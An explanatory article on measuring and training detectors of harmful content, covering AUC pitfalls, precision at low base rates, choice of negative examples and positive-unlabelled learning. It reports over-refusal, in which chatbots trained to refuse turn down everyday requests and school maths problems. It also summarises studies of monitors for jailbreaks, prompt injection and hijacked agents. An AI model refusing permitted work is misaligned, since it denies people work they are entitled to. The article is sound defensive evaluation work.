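When a test set contains several kinds of harmless content, the detector's AUC is an average of its AUCs against each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the harmless messages. Suppose the harmless messages with logits 4.4 and 3.9 are jokes about killing someone, and the other three are about dinner. The detector correctly orders 7 of the 10 pairs that include a joke (an AUC of 0.70) and all 15 pairs that include a dinner message (an AUC of 1). Its overall AUC is therefore 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88.

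A tester could raise this figure by adding more messages about dinner. With 98 of them and the same two jokes, the AUC would be 0.994, though the detector would be no better at recognising jokes.

This effect is large in practice. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), detectors that read a language model's internal activations were trained on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. The test paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that the AUC on such pairs fell to between 0.59 and 0.69.

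A test set can also make detection too easy by accident. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and flag agents that an outsider has hijacked. One detector, which used the words in the record, had an AUC of 0.999 on the synthetic benchmark that supplied its training data, but only 0.520 on a second benchmark.

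Abbasi and colleagues traced this to the synthetic records, which were generated from a different template for each category. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary training records but only 5% of the hijacked ones. With such cues, the detector could rank the test records almost perfectly without learning much about hijacking. A dataset that pairs generated threats with harmless messages from another source could have the same weakness, and the AUC would not reveal it.

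### When harm is rare

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but precision does. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A detector that flags everything has a precision of π, whether its AUC is 0.50 or 0.99.

Precision can be poor even for a detector trained on both classes. One of the hijacking detectors, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.879. Its threshold was set on training data to catch 80% of hijacked runs. On test data, it caught 77% of them and flagged 19% of the harmless runs. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 runs would include 20 hijacked ones. The detector would catch about 15 of them and raise about 188 false alarms, for a precision of 0.076.

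The false-positive rate of 19% averages over two groups of harmless runs. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of what the benchmark calls hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless test runs. At the same base rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless run were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. A team that plans its review staffing around a precision of 0.117 could face about three times as many false alarms as it expected.

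Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed both classes, the share of attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86% across evaluations, but no evaluation varied its own share. Four of the eleven reported a measure that covers all thresholds.

Low false-positive rates cause a further problem, because they take up so little of the ROC curve. Imagine a detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 5% and catches everything from there on. Its curve runs along the bottom for the first twentieth of the width and along the top for the rest, so its AUC is 0.95. More generally, a detector with an AUC of A must have a recall of at least

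(A − 1 + f) / f

at a false-positive rate of f. If A is no higher than 1 − f, this guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing even 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 1% takes an AUC of 0.995.

Some real detectors come close to this worst case. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals to spot jailbreak prompts, across twelve families of prompts and four chatbots. (AUROC is another name for the AUC.) For one family, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts when its threshold was set to target a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-2, its AUC for the same family was 0.942, and its recall jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

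On Llama-3, choosing a detector by AUC would also mislead anyone who needs few false positives. Averaged over the twelve families, MTK had an AUC of 0.962 but a recall of only 17.4% at a 1% false-positive target. A simple linear classifier had a lower AUC, 0.938, but its recall was 41.6%, the highest of any internal detector in the study.

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish these operating-point failures from ranking failures. The detector HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.09 for the same family on Llama-3, so it nearly always ranked those prompts below harmless ones. No threshold could make that ranking useful. For MTK, however, allowing slightly more false positives sometimes greatly improved detection.

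*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar gap for monitors of language models and agents. One monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of positives with a false-alarm budget of 5%. Another had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases, though this is weaker evidence because Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance. The AUC also treats each attempt at a task as a separate item, while the budget applies to a whole case of ten attempts, any of which can raise the alarm. A system that flags whole conversations has the same mismatch if its developer computes the AUC on single messages.

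Even a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages. On the English gambling-harm cases, the service's risk scores had an AUC of 1.000, meaning that every harmful case scored higher than every harmless one. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A positives-only detector makes the opposite error, flagging harmless cases. AUC doesn't reveal either error because it measures only how the cases are ranked.

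### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It makes false alarms more visible than a ROC curve does when harm is rare, because precision compares them with the number of correct flags. The area under the curve, usually called AUPRC, is roughly equal to the base rate for random scores, so an area of 0.2 is worse than chance on a balanced test set but ten times the chance level when 2% of items are positive.

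The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, so comparing areas from test sets with different base rates is misleading. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recalculated precision at each threshold for several chosen base rates. The logistic regression with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision-recall area of 0.523 at a base rate of 10% and 0.232 at 2%. Random scores got about 0.02 at 2%.

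The area still covers thresholds that nobody would use, and it can conceal weak performance at very low false-positive rates. Hu, Piet and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, an early guard model, on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which about 7% in the test set were toxic. The model had an AUPRC of 70% and, at its best threshold, an accuracy of 95.5%. (Calling every prompt harmless would give 92.9%.) These were its recalls at different false-positive rates:

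| False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% |

Whether this detector is useful depends on how many false positives a service can accept. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 8% for the first row and about 33% for the second.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Holding detectors to the same false-positive rate also makes comparisons between them fair. As Mishra and colleagues point out, any monitor catches more harm by flagging more, so comparing monitors at their own thresholds mixes up ranking with calibration. A positives-only detector would beat almost every competitor on recall in such a comparison. To compare activation-based monitors with a chatbot's own refusals, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the chatbot refused. Monitors reading the position just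 before the reply then caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the chatbot refused 32%.

For the ten messages, fixed-rate recall distinguishes a usable ranking from a constant score, as the AUC does, and also shows how much harm the detector could catch without false alarms.

| Measure | Same score for every message | The ten logits above |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at the default threshold | 100% | 100% |
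| False-positive rate at the default threshold | 100% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Recall with no false positives | 0% | 60% |

The drawback is that measuring low false-positive rates requires many harmless examples. A rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat's 4,721 harmless test prompts allows only four false positives, so relabelling a few prompts could change the result. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% takes at least 299 cases and a limit of 0.1% takes at least 2,995. Even with enough cases, the detector may not catch anything at that threshold.

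Other measures also use the area under the curve but emphasize low false-positive rates. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) uses partial AUC, the area within a chosen range of false-positive rates. In the ten-message example, the partial AUC from 0 to 20% is 0.12 out of a possible 0.20. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses an AUC on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low rates, and finds that it closely tracks recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These measures help in choosing between models, but an operator who wants to know how many threats will get through still needs the recall itself.

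A team that sends flagged items to human reviewers should also compute the AUC among just those items. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 4,054 alarms from two safety monitors, of which 638 were false. The monitors' scores separated false alarms from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.49, so sorting the queue by score would have been no better than shuffling it. For a detector that flags everything, the AUC among flagged items is the overall AUC. If that is high, sorting by score can still put the review queue in a useful order, provided the system stores the scores to enough decimal places.

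### What a report should include

Recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use are the most important figures for a detector that may have been trained only on positive examples. The AUC should come next, because it indicates whether the detector has a ranking worth keeping. It should be calculated from logits or unrounded scores and reported with the share of tied pairs.

A report should also give precision at one or more realistic base rates, and recall at a false-positive rate acceptable for the service. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment. When they set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false positives on curated instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chatbot. They also recommend reporting recall separately for each family of harmful prompts, because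 an average can hide a family that the detector misses almost completely.

False-positive rates need a similar breakdown by type of harmless content. In Tuzhykov's example, the service flagged 5.8% of harmless messages that were minimal edits of harmful ones and 1.3% of other legitimate messages on the same topic. It flagged none of the educational texts, accounts of past incidents or unrelated everyday messages. A single false-positive rate would have depended on how many of each type the test included.

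Results from small test sets also need confidence intervals, especially when there are no false positives. In three of the six English categories, the service flagged none of the roughly 120 harmless cases, so its measured precision was 100%. But the 95% interval for the false-positive rate extends to 3.2%. Tuzhykov combines that upper limit with the lower limit for recall and calculates that precision could be as low as about 20% at a base rate of 1%.

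## Which negative examples repair the detector, and how many are needed?

A detector trained only on positive examples needs harmless ones too, and even one changes its training. Each harmless example pushes down the offset, the constant added to every message's logit, in proportion to the score the detector currently gives that example. Suppose training on threats alone has raised every message's score to 0.99. Each threat now pushes the offset up by 0.01, while a soup recipe labelled harmless pushes it down by 0.99, enough to cancel the push from 99 threats.

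The weights change in the same way, except that an example affects only the features it contains. If the threat "I'll kill you tonight" and the harmless message "See you tonight" both score 0.5, then with a step size of 1, the threat raises the weight of each of its words by 0.5, and the harmless message lowers the weights of its words by the same amount. The changes to "you", "tonight" and the offset cancel. "Kill" and "I'll" end up with higher weights and "see" with a lower one. The increase for "I'll" is a mistake, and correcting it takes another harmless message that contains the word.

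The training signal from a negative example shrinks as the detector improves. Once recipes score 0.02, another recipe gives a signal of only 0.02 and changes the detector very little. A joke about murdering a friend at chess that still scores 0.95 gives a signal almost 50 times as large.

### What each kind of negative corrects

| Kind of negative | Example for a threat detector | Error it mainly corrects |
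|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary content | A soup recipe | Flagging everything |
| Positive from another category | A scam that demands payment | Flagging anything hostile or harmful as a threat |
| Near-miss negative | A joke about murdering a friend at chess | Flagging violent words whatever they mean |
| Minimally edited pair | "I'll kill you tonight" with "at chess" added | Relying on style, length or other habits of the training threats |

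A small linear detector shows why one kind of negative example can't replace another. It has an offset and three yes-or-no features: whether the message contains a violent word, whether it addresses the reader, and whether the sender intends harm. A threat has all three. The scam addresses the reader and its sender intends harm, the chess joke addresses the reader and contains a violent word, and the recipe has none of the features.

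As Soudry and colleagues showed, gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights (including the offset) that give every positive a logit of at least 1 and every negative a logit of at most −1. For this detector, those weights produce the following logits, where anything above 0 is a flag:

| Negatives in training | Recipe | Scam | Chess joke | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
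| Recipe | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Recipe and scam | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe and joke | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Recipe, scam and joke | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

With the recipe as the only negative, the detector no longer flags everything, but it still flags any message with at least two of the features. Adding the scam makes the joke's score worse, because only the violent word separates the threat from the scam, so all the weight moves to that word. Adding the joke instead moves all the weight to intent, and the detector then flags scams as threats. With all three negatives, the violent word and the intent each get a weight of 2, while addressing the reader and the offset each get −1.5. Among messages that address the reader, the detector then flags only those with both violence and intent. It would still flag a harmless remark about a violent film if the remark didn't address the reader,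 with a logit of 0.5, because the training data include no negative of that kind.

Real embeddings have no ready-made feature for intent, so a detector must learn one from wording, which takes many more examples than this small model needs. The joke and the threat in the small model also form a minimally edited pair, differing in only one feature. A real joke also differs from a threat in length, vocabulary and style, and the detector may use those differences instead of intent.

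Kaushik and colleagues tested minimal edits in a 2020 study by revising documents just enough to reverse their labels. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore pairs each narrow type of harmful request with a plausible harmless one instead of a lightly altered copy. For arson, the harmless prompts are about fire investigation and use the same words, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point".

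Their set of 1.26 million prompts is 35.0% harmful, 47.9% harmless but close to a harmful category, and 17.2% ordinary. They keep the two harmless groups separate because each corrects different false positives. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of their two models had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger model's false-positive rate was 3.5%. These rates reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much each group contributed.

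HaloGuard follows a design from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples for both. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The developers also add harmless queries from contractors. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

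With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a held-out test, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused far more of this traffic, but it was designed mainly for robustness, so harmless data can't account for all of the improvement.

### Identity terms in toxicity detectors

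Toxicity detectors had a milder version of this fault in the late 2010s. Their developers had plenty of harmless comments, but words such as "gay" and "woman" appeared unusually often in abusive ones, so the detectors treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity. The best-known case was Perspective API, from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reduced the bias by balancing the toxic uses of these words with presumably non-toxic text from Wikipedia articles.

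A word doesn't need to appear mostly in toxic comments to cause this. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, used a dataset from the defunct platform Civil Comments. Among comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. They built a balanced training set with 50,000 comments for each combination of toxic or non-toxic and with or without an identity term, partly by generating paraphrases. These are the results for their best model:

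| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, comments with identity terms | 3% | 11% |
| False-positive rate, other comments | 1% | 6% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After Reichert and colleagues rebalanced the training data, the model wrongly flagged almost four times as many comments with identity terms, and the gap between the two false-positive rates grew from 2 to 5 percentage points. They conclude that rebalancing reduced the bias, because the ratio between the rates fell from about 3 to about 2. False positives probably rose because rebalancing also raised the toxic share of the training data from 8% to 50%. The kind of negatives changed at the same time, but the class mix seems to have had the larger effect.

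The rise in AUC may not mean much either. The published error rates suggest that the AUC was calculated from verdicts, in which case the rise could reflect higher recall rather than a better ranking.

Their model did beat Perspective API on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity. It wrongly flagged 6.9% of them, compared with 10.3% for Perspective, assuming that none was toxic. The model's errors included a Ramadan greeting and a tweet for Transgender Day of Visibility. Most identity terms in its training data concerned gender and race, and harmless comments about women do little to correct the weight a model gives to the word "Muslim".

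### Negatives made from the detector's own mistakes

Developers can also search for the words that wrongly trigger a detector instead of guessing them. Li and Liu (2024) did this in *InjecGuard* for prompt injection, where over-flagging can be extreme. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, the trigger-word test that Li and Liu created.

Li and Liu first trained a detector on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks. They then gave it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so every flag exposed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, added those sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

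| Generated negatives | False-positive rate on NotInject | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Harmless prompts already outnumbered attacks by about four to one, so the false positives weren't caused by a shortage of negative examples. Adding a thousand well-chosen sentences, under 2% of the harmless data, and retraining from scratch cut the false-positive rate by almost two-thirds. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector with the new sentences, the rate was still 31.9%.

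Before generating any negatives, Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in their data, such as CSV and log files. This raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. A team that keeps adding newly discovered attacks to its training data should probably add harmless examples in the same formats each time.

The NotInject result somewhat overstates the improvement, because Li and Liu used the same model and the same kind of prompt to write both the test sentences and the new training sentences. On a separate set of difficult harmless prompts, the false-positive rate fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

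*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested whether the repair carries over to particular applications, such as shopping or travel assistants. In five of six applications, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of attacks. Being wrong this often in both classes may mean the labels were swapped during testing, so the result is weak evidence that the repair failed.

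For three of the applications, Kholkar and Ahuja added attacks and harmless trigger-word prompts written for that application. Their own detectors had a false-positive rate of at most about 2% there, although the pair had generated only 339 harmless training prompts across all six applications. On NotInject, the rate was 21.0%, compared with InjecGuard's 12.7%. The new negatives evidently worked best in the settings they were written for.

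### One text with two questions

A team with several harm categories can use each category's positives as negatives for the others. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, used this method to train a guard model that receives a text and a yes-or-no question about it. A violent text appears once with a question about violence, labelled "yes", and again with a question about another category, labelled "no". Because the text is the same, the model can't answer both correctly just by recognising harmful text in general. The model also trains on safe texts paired with a question asking whether they are harmful.

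Questions about absent categories far outnumber questions about present ones, so the developers repeat each positive example with different wording. To teach finer distinctions, a language model rewrites a safe text to violate one category but not a closely related one, then writes a question about each. This produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples.

Calvi and colleagues tested the effect on a validation set whose negatives belong to a closely related harm category. The false-positive rates below are estimates from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

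| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | about 8% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | about 50% |
| Final mixture of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | about 13% |

Training on the generated pairs raised F1 by 23 points, but the model then flagged about half of the negatives. This may be because the rewritten texts were all harmful in some way, and because each could produce several "yes" examples but only one "no", since a text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it. The developers brought the false-positive rate back down by averaging the model's weights with those of a model trained only on public data and, to a small extent, those of a general-purpose model.

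Shieldstral flagged 34% of random Bluesky posts in the tests by Majumdar and colleagues. Those tests used a different policy, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that can tell one harm from another may not be able to recognise harmless content.

### Evidence from models trained to refuse

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is a related task, with refusals in place of flags. Some refusal experiments, unlike the detector studies, include a condition with no harmless examples in the training data.

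In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to retrieve documents from one legally. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts before training and 100% after training on harmful prompts alone. The trained model also refused 96% of paraphrases that kept only the general idea, such as how to obtain documents safely from an office.

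They then compared two sources of harmless training data: about 22,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection, and just 248 of the harmless twins.

| Share of prompts | With 22,000 ordinary requests | With 248 harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking prompts refused | 99.9% | 59.2% |
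| Harmful prompts answered (SorryBench) | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The twins did much better on harmless prompts but somewhat worse on safety. A Qwen model and two other training methods showed the same pattern. But it is strange that a model with 22,000 ordinary requests in its training data would refuse nearly every school maths problem. Lu and colleagues used 20,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 harmful ones and found far milder over-refusal. The size of the gap may therefore be partly due to how Xue and colleagues weighted the harmful and harmless data.

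They also varied how closely the harmless training data resembled the harmful prompts. When they replaced the twins with looser paraphrases, the refusal rate on everyday requests rose from 21.1% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful prompts answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained models to refuse political persuasion but still answer factual political questions. Training on refusals alone made the models refuse far too many safe prompts, though the effect was smaller than in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. One model's refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

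They then created pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. For example, one prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. Adding 4,986 harmless prompts of this kind cut the refusal rate for harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. The refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

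A second comparison shows more clearly what these prompts add, because the baseline model had already trained on 5,000 general harmless examples. It still refused 53% of the harmless prompts in the pairs. With 5,000 paired prompts added, it refused 4.6%, but its refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, so the improvement did not extend to that benchmark. In another model, the same addition cut refusals of the harmless paired prompts from 82% to 29%, which is still a lot of over-refusal. Results varied by up to 8 percentage points between two random seeds, much less than these effects.

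### The ratio of negatives to positives

Adding negatives of any kind also changes the class mix. If the detector cannot distinguish a group of positives from a group of negatives, doubling the number of negatives lowers the logit for both groups by log 2, or about 0.69. An item that scored 0.60 would then score 0.43 and no longer be flagged at the default threshold.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that doubling the share of safe examples from an even mix made the guard more permissive, so that it began to label some borderline unsafe items safe. The Qwen team used this effect to find borderline items in their training data. They split the data in half, trained two models on one half with different class mixes, and had both label the other half. They labelled an item "controversial" if the models disagreed about it.

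Qwen3Guard's strict mode treats items labeled controversial as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe, so one trained model supports both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the model with extra safe examples as the strict one, but this contradicts the report's own finding and is probably an error.

Which mode is better depends on the benchmark. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, its F1 was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The two benchmarks apparently have different thresholds for what counts as harmful, and changing the class mix can't make a detector match both.

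Class weights can correct a bad ratio of harmful to harmless examples, but they add no new kinds of content. If a detector's training set has only ten harmless messages, all of them recipes, it can't learn about harmless jokes from them, however they are weighted. It therefore makes sense to choose the kinds of negatives first and adjust the ratio afterwards.

### Wrong labels and telltale styles

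Near-miss negatives are the easiest to mislabel because they lie close to the boundary. Once ordinary negatives score 0.02, a real threat that is mislabelled as harmless and scores 0.98 affects training as much as 49 of them. If the training set contains 250 similar veiled threats, 100 labelled correctly and 150 labelled harmless, their score settles around 0.4 and the detector misses them all.

Generated negatives need checking because some may be harmful. López-Ávila and colleagues had a guard model review 12,175 generated prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, and it rejected 157 as harmful. HaloGuard's developers instruct their generator to reject harmful requests disguised as fiction or history, which might otherwise end up among the negatives. Calvi and colleagues remove examples when a language model disagrees with the dataset's label.

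If the filtering model over-flags, it will reject the harmless prompts that the new detector most needs in its training data, and the detector may learn the same mistakes. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the rejected prompts. Treating unlabelled messages as negatives is also risky because some may be threats, a problem that positive-unlabelled methods address.

Differences in style between the two classes can inflate an AUC, and they also harm training. If all the threats come from real users and a language model wrote all the harmless messages, the detector can learn to associate typos with threats and flag harmless messages that contain typos.

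The best protection is to make the harmful and harmless examples vary in the same ways. HaloGuard's generator starts from the style of a real prompt and writes a harmful example and its harmless counterpart together, so both have a similar length and tone. Its training data also includes every language in both classes, so that the model doesn't treat a foreign language as a sign of an attack. The Qwen team pairs prompts such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. That pair stops the detector from treating "how to make" as suspicious, but the detector can't learn harmless uses of "bomb" from it.

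### How many are enough?

The number of negatives needed varies by detector because harmless content takes many forms. The offset is a single number, so a few dozen varied, properly weighted examples may be enough to lower it, but each misleading word or format needs its own negatives. Small additions can work well when they supply a kind of example the training data lacked, as with the 20 Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues added to their outlier detector. Bose and Su's improvement from 5% non-hate posts also suggests that small additions can help, though its cause is unclear.

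The studies above used between 248 and about 5,000 near-miss negatives to correct one family of errors. A sensible approach is to start with a few hundred, retrain from scratch, and measure the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless content. If errors remain for one kind, the next batch should contain more of it. The test examples must come from a different source, or at least a different generator, because otherwise a lower false-positive rate may only mean that the detector has learned the style of the new negatives.

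Evaluators need to measure recall on difficult positives as well as false positives. In the InjecGuard experiment, balanced accuracy over the attacks and the NotInject prompts was 70% with no generated negatives, 78% with 500, and 82% with either 1,000 or 2,000. The main effect of the second thousand was to reduce false positives while increasing missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the best number could be different for another detector.

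In López-Ávila and colleagues' study, balanced accuracy on the paired prompts rose from 79% to 92%. The pairs therefore helped the model separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though it refused fewer harmful prompts. Neither study reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it isn't clear how much of the lost recall a different threshold could restore.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common near-misses are in real traffic. Suppose a threat detector's error rates changed by the same amounts as that model's, and its traffic included 1,000 threats and 2,000 violent jokes. It would wrongly flag about 580 fewer jokes and miss about 42 more threats. If there were only 100 jokes, it would still miss about 42 more threats but wrongly flag only about 29 fewer jokes.

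## What can be done with positives and unlabelled content?

A team with 1,000 known threats and a pool of 100,000 unread chat messages can label the whole pool harmless, although about 810 of those labels would be wrong at the 0.81% base rate mentioned earlier.

A detector can tolerate this mislabelling. Suppose every threat is unmistakable. Threats then appear in training 1,000 times with the right label and about 810 times with the wrong one, so a well-fitted detector gives them a score of about 1,000 / 1,810, or 0.55. A soup recipe appears only with the label "harmless" and scores close to 0. The detector no longer flags everything, and it still catches threats at the default threshold, though only narrowly. If 4% of the pool were threats, their score would fall to 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.20, and the detector would flag nothing at that threshold. It would still rank threats above recipes,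 so lowering the threshold would let it catch them.

*VLMGuard* (2024), a method for detecting malicious prompts, models the prompts that reach a deployed chatbot as mostly benign, with a small malicious share. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic but not for a pool that somebody has already filtered, such as the British reports of suspicious texts described earlier, where 40% of the messages were scams. In *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a method that treats unlabelled items as negatives, some of them wrongly labelled. It worked well when the pool contained few positives, but did worse than random guessing on two datasets with 64% and 90% positives.

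### Dividing by the labelled share

Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for the hidden positives. Suppose a service's logs contain 1,000 harmful messages, and moderators have labelled 200 of them. A detector that learns to separate labelled messages from unlabelled ones estimates the probability that a message has a label, which is lower than the probability that it is harmful. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the two differ only by a constant factor:

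P(harmful | message) = P(labelled | message) / c

Here c is the share of harmful messages that have a label, in this case 0.2, so a score of 0.15 becomes 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. The formula holds because harmless messages never get a label, and harmful ones get one with probability c regardless of their content.

No message should score above 0.2 before the correction, so the default threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful message. The equivalent threshold for uncorrected scores is 0.5c, or 0.1. The correction divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC.

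Developers rarely know c, but they can estimate it by averaging the detector's scores on labelled positives held back from training. In a simulation by Elkan and Noto, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. The method assumes that the labelled examples are unmistakably harmful. If they are ambiguous, with an average probability of harm of 80%, the estimate falls to 0.16, and a score of 0.15 is corrected to 0.94 instead of 0.75. Human coders often disagree about threats, so this correction will probably make a threat detector flag somewhat too much.

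Elkan and Noto's other method retrains the detector with two copies of each unlabelled item, one positive and one negative. If g is the uncorrected score, the positive copy gets the weight

((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

and the negative copy gets the rest. A message with a score of 0.15 counts as 0.71 of a positive and 0.29 of a negative.

They tested both methods on a protein database, with 2,453 labelled positives and 4,906 unlabelled records. They had already identified 348 positives among the unlabelled records by hand, so they could compare the results with full labelling:

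| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | 0.947 | 0.991 |
| Dividing by c | 0.931 | 0.990 |
| Weighted copies | 0.942 | 0.990 |

Very little was lost, but this was an easy case because about 88% of the positives had labels. A harm detector may have labels for only a few percent of its positives.

### Subtracting the hidden positives from the loss

Another family of methods corrects the loss instead of the scores. If π is the base rate, training with full labels would minimise

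π × (average cost of positives) + (1 − π) × (average cost of negatives)

Without labelled negatives, the second term has to come from the pool. Label the whole pool harmless, and call its average cost U. Positives make up a share π of the pool, and they contribute πC₋ to U, where C₋ is the average cost of labelling a positive harmless. The developer can measure C₋ on the known positives. Subtracting πC₋ from U leaves the negatives' contribution, so the full estimate is

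πC₊ + U − πC₋

where C₊ is the average cost of the known positives under their correct label.

For example, suppose that 10% of the pool are threats, and that the detector gives threats a score of 0.9 and everything else 0.1. If every message is labelled harmless, the cross-entropy loss is 2.30 for each threat and 0.105 for each harmless message. U is then 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.325. Subtracting the threats' contribution of 0.230 leaves 0.095, which is the harmless messages' contribution.

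This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over random samples. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite an earlier comparison of error bounds. With n₊ known positives and a pool of size u, this kind of training is likely to beat ordinary training on n₋ labelled negatives if

π/√n₊ + 1/√u < (1 − π)/√n₋

With 1,000 labelled threats, 100,000 unlabelled messages and a base rate of 1%, the inequality holds for up to about 81,000 labelled negatives. So when harm is rare, a random pool is almost as useful as a random set of negatives. But the pool contains few near-miss negatives, so a team that needs them must still find or write them.

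### Why the estimate falls below zero

The comparison assumes a model that isn't very flexible. A large neural network can memorise the 1,000 known threats and give each a logit of 20, while scoring the whole pool close to 0, including the hidden threats. Labelling a known threat harmless then costs about 20, so with a base rate of 10% the estimate is

0 + 0 − 0.1 × 20 = −2

The true loss can't be negative, but raising the logits further lowers its estimate without limit. This happens even though the network has only memorised its training examples and misses new threats.

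Kiryo and colleagues fix this by preventing the negatives' estimated contribution from falling below zero:

πC₊ + max(0, U − πC₋)

Their algorithm checks this contribution on each small batch of training data. If it is negative, the next step raises it instead of lowering the loss further.

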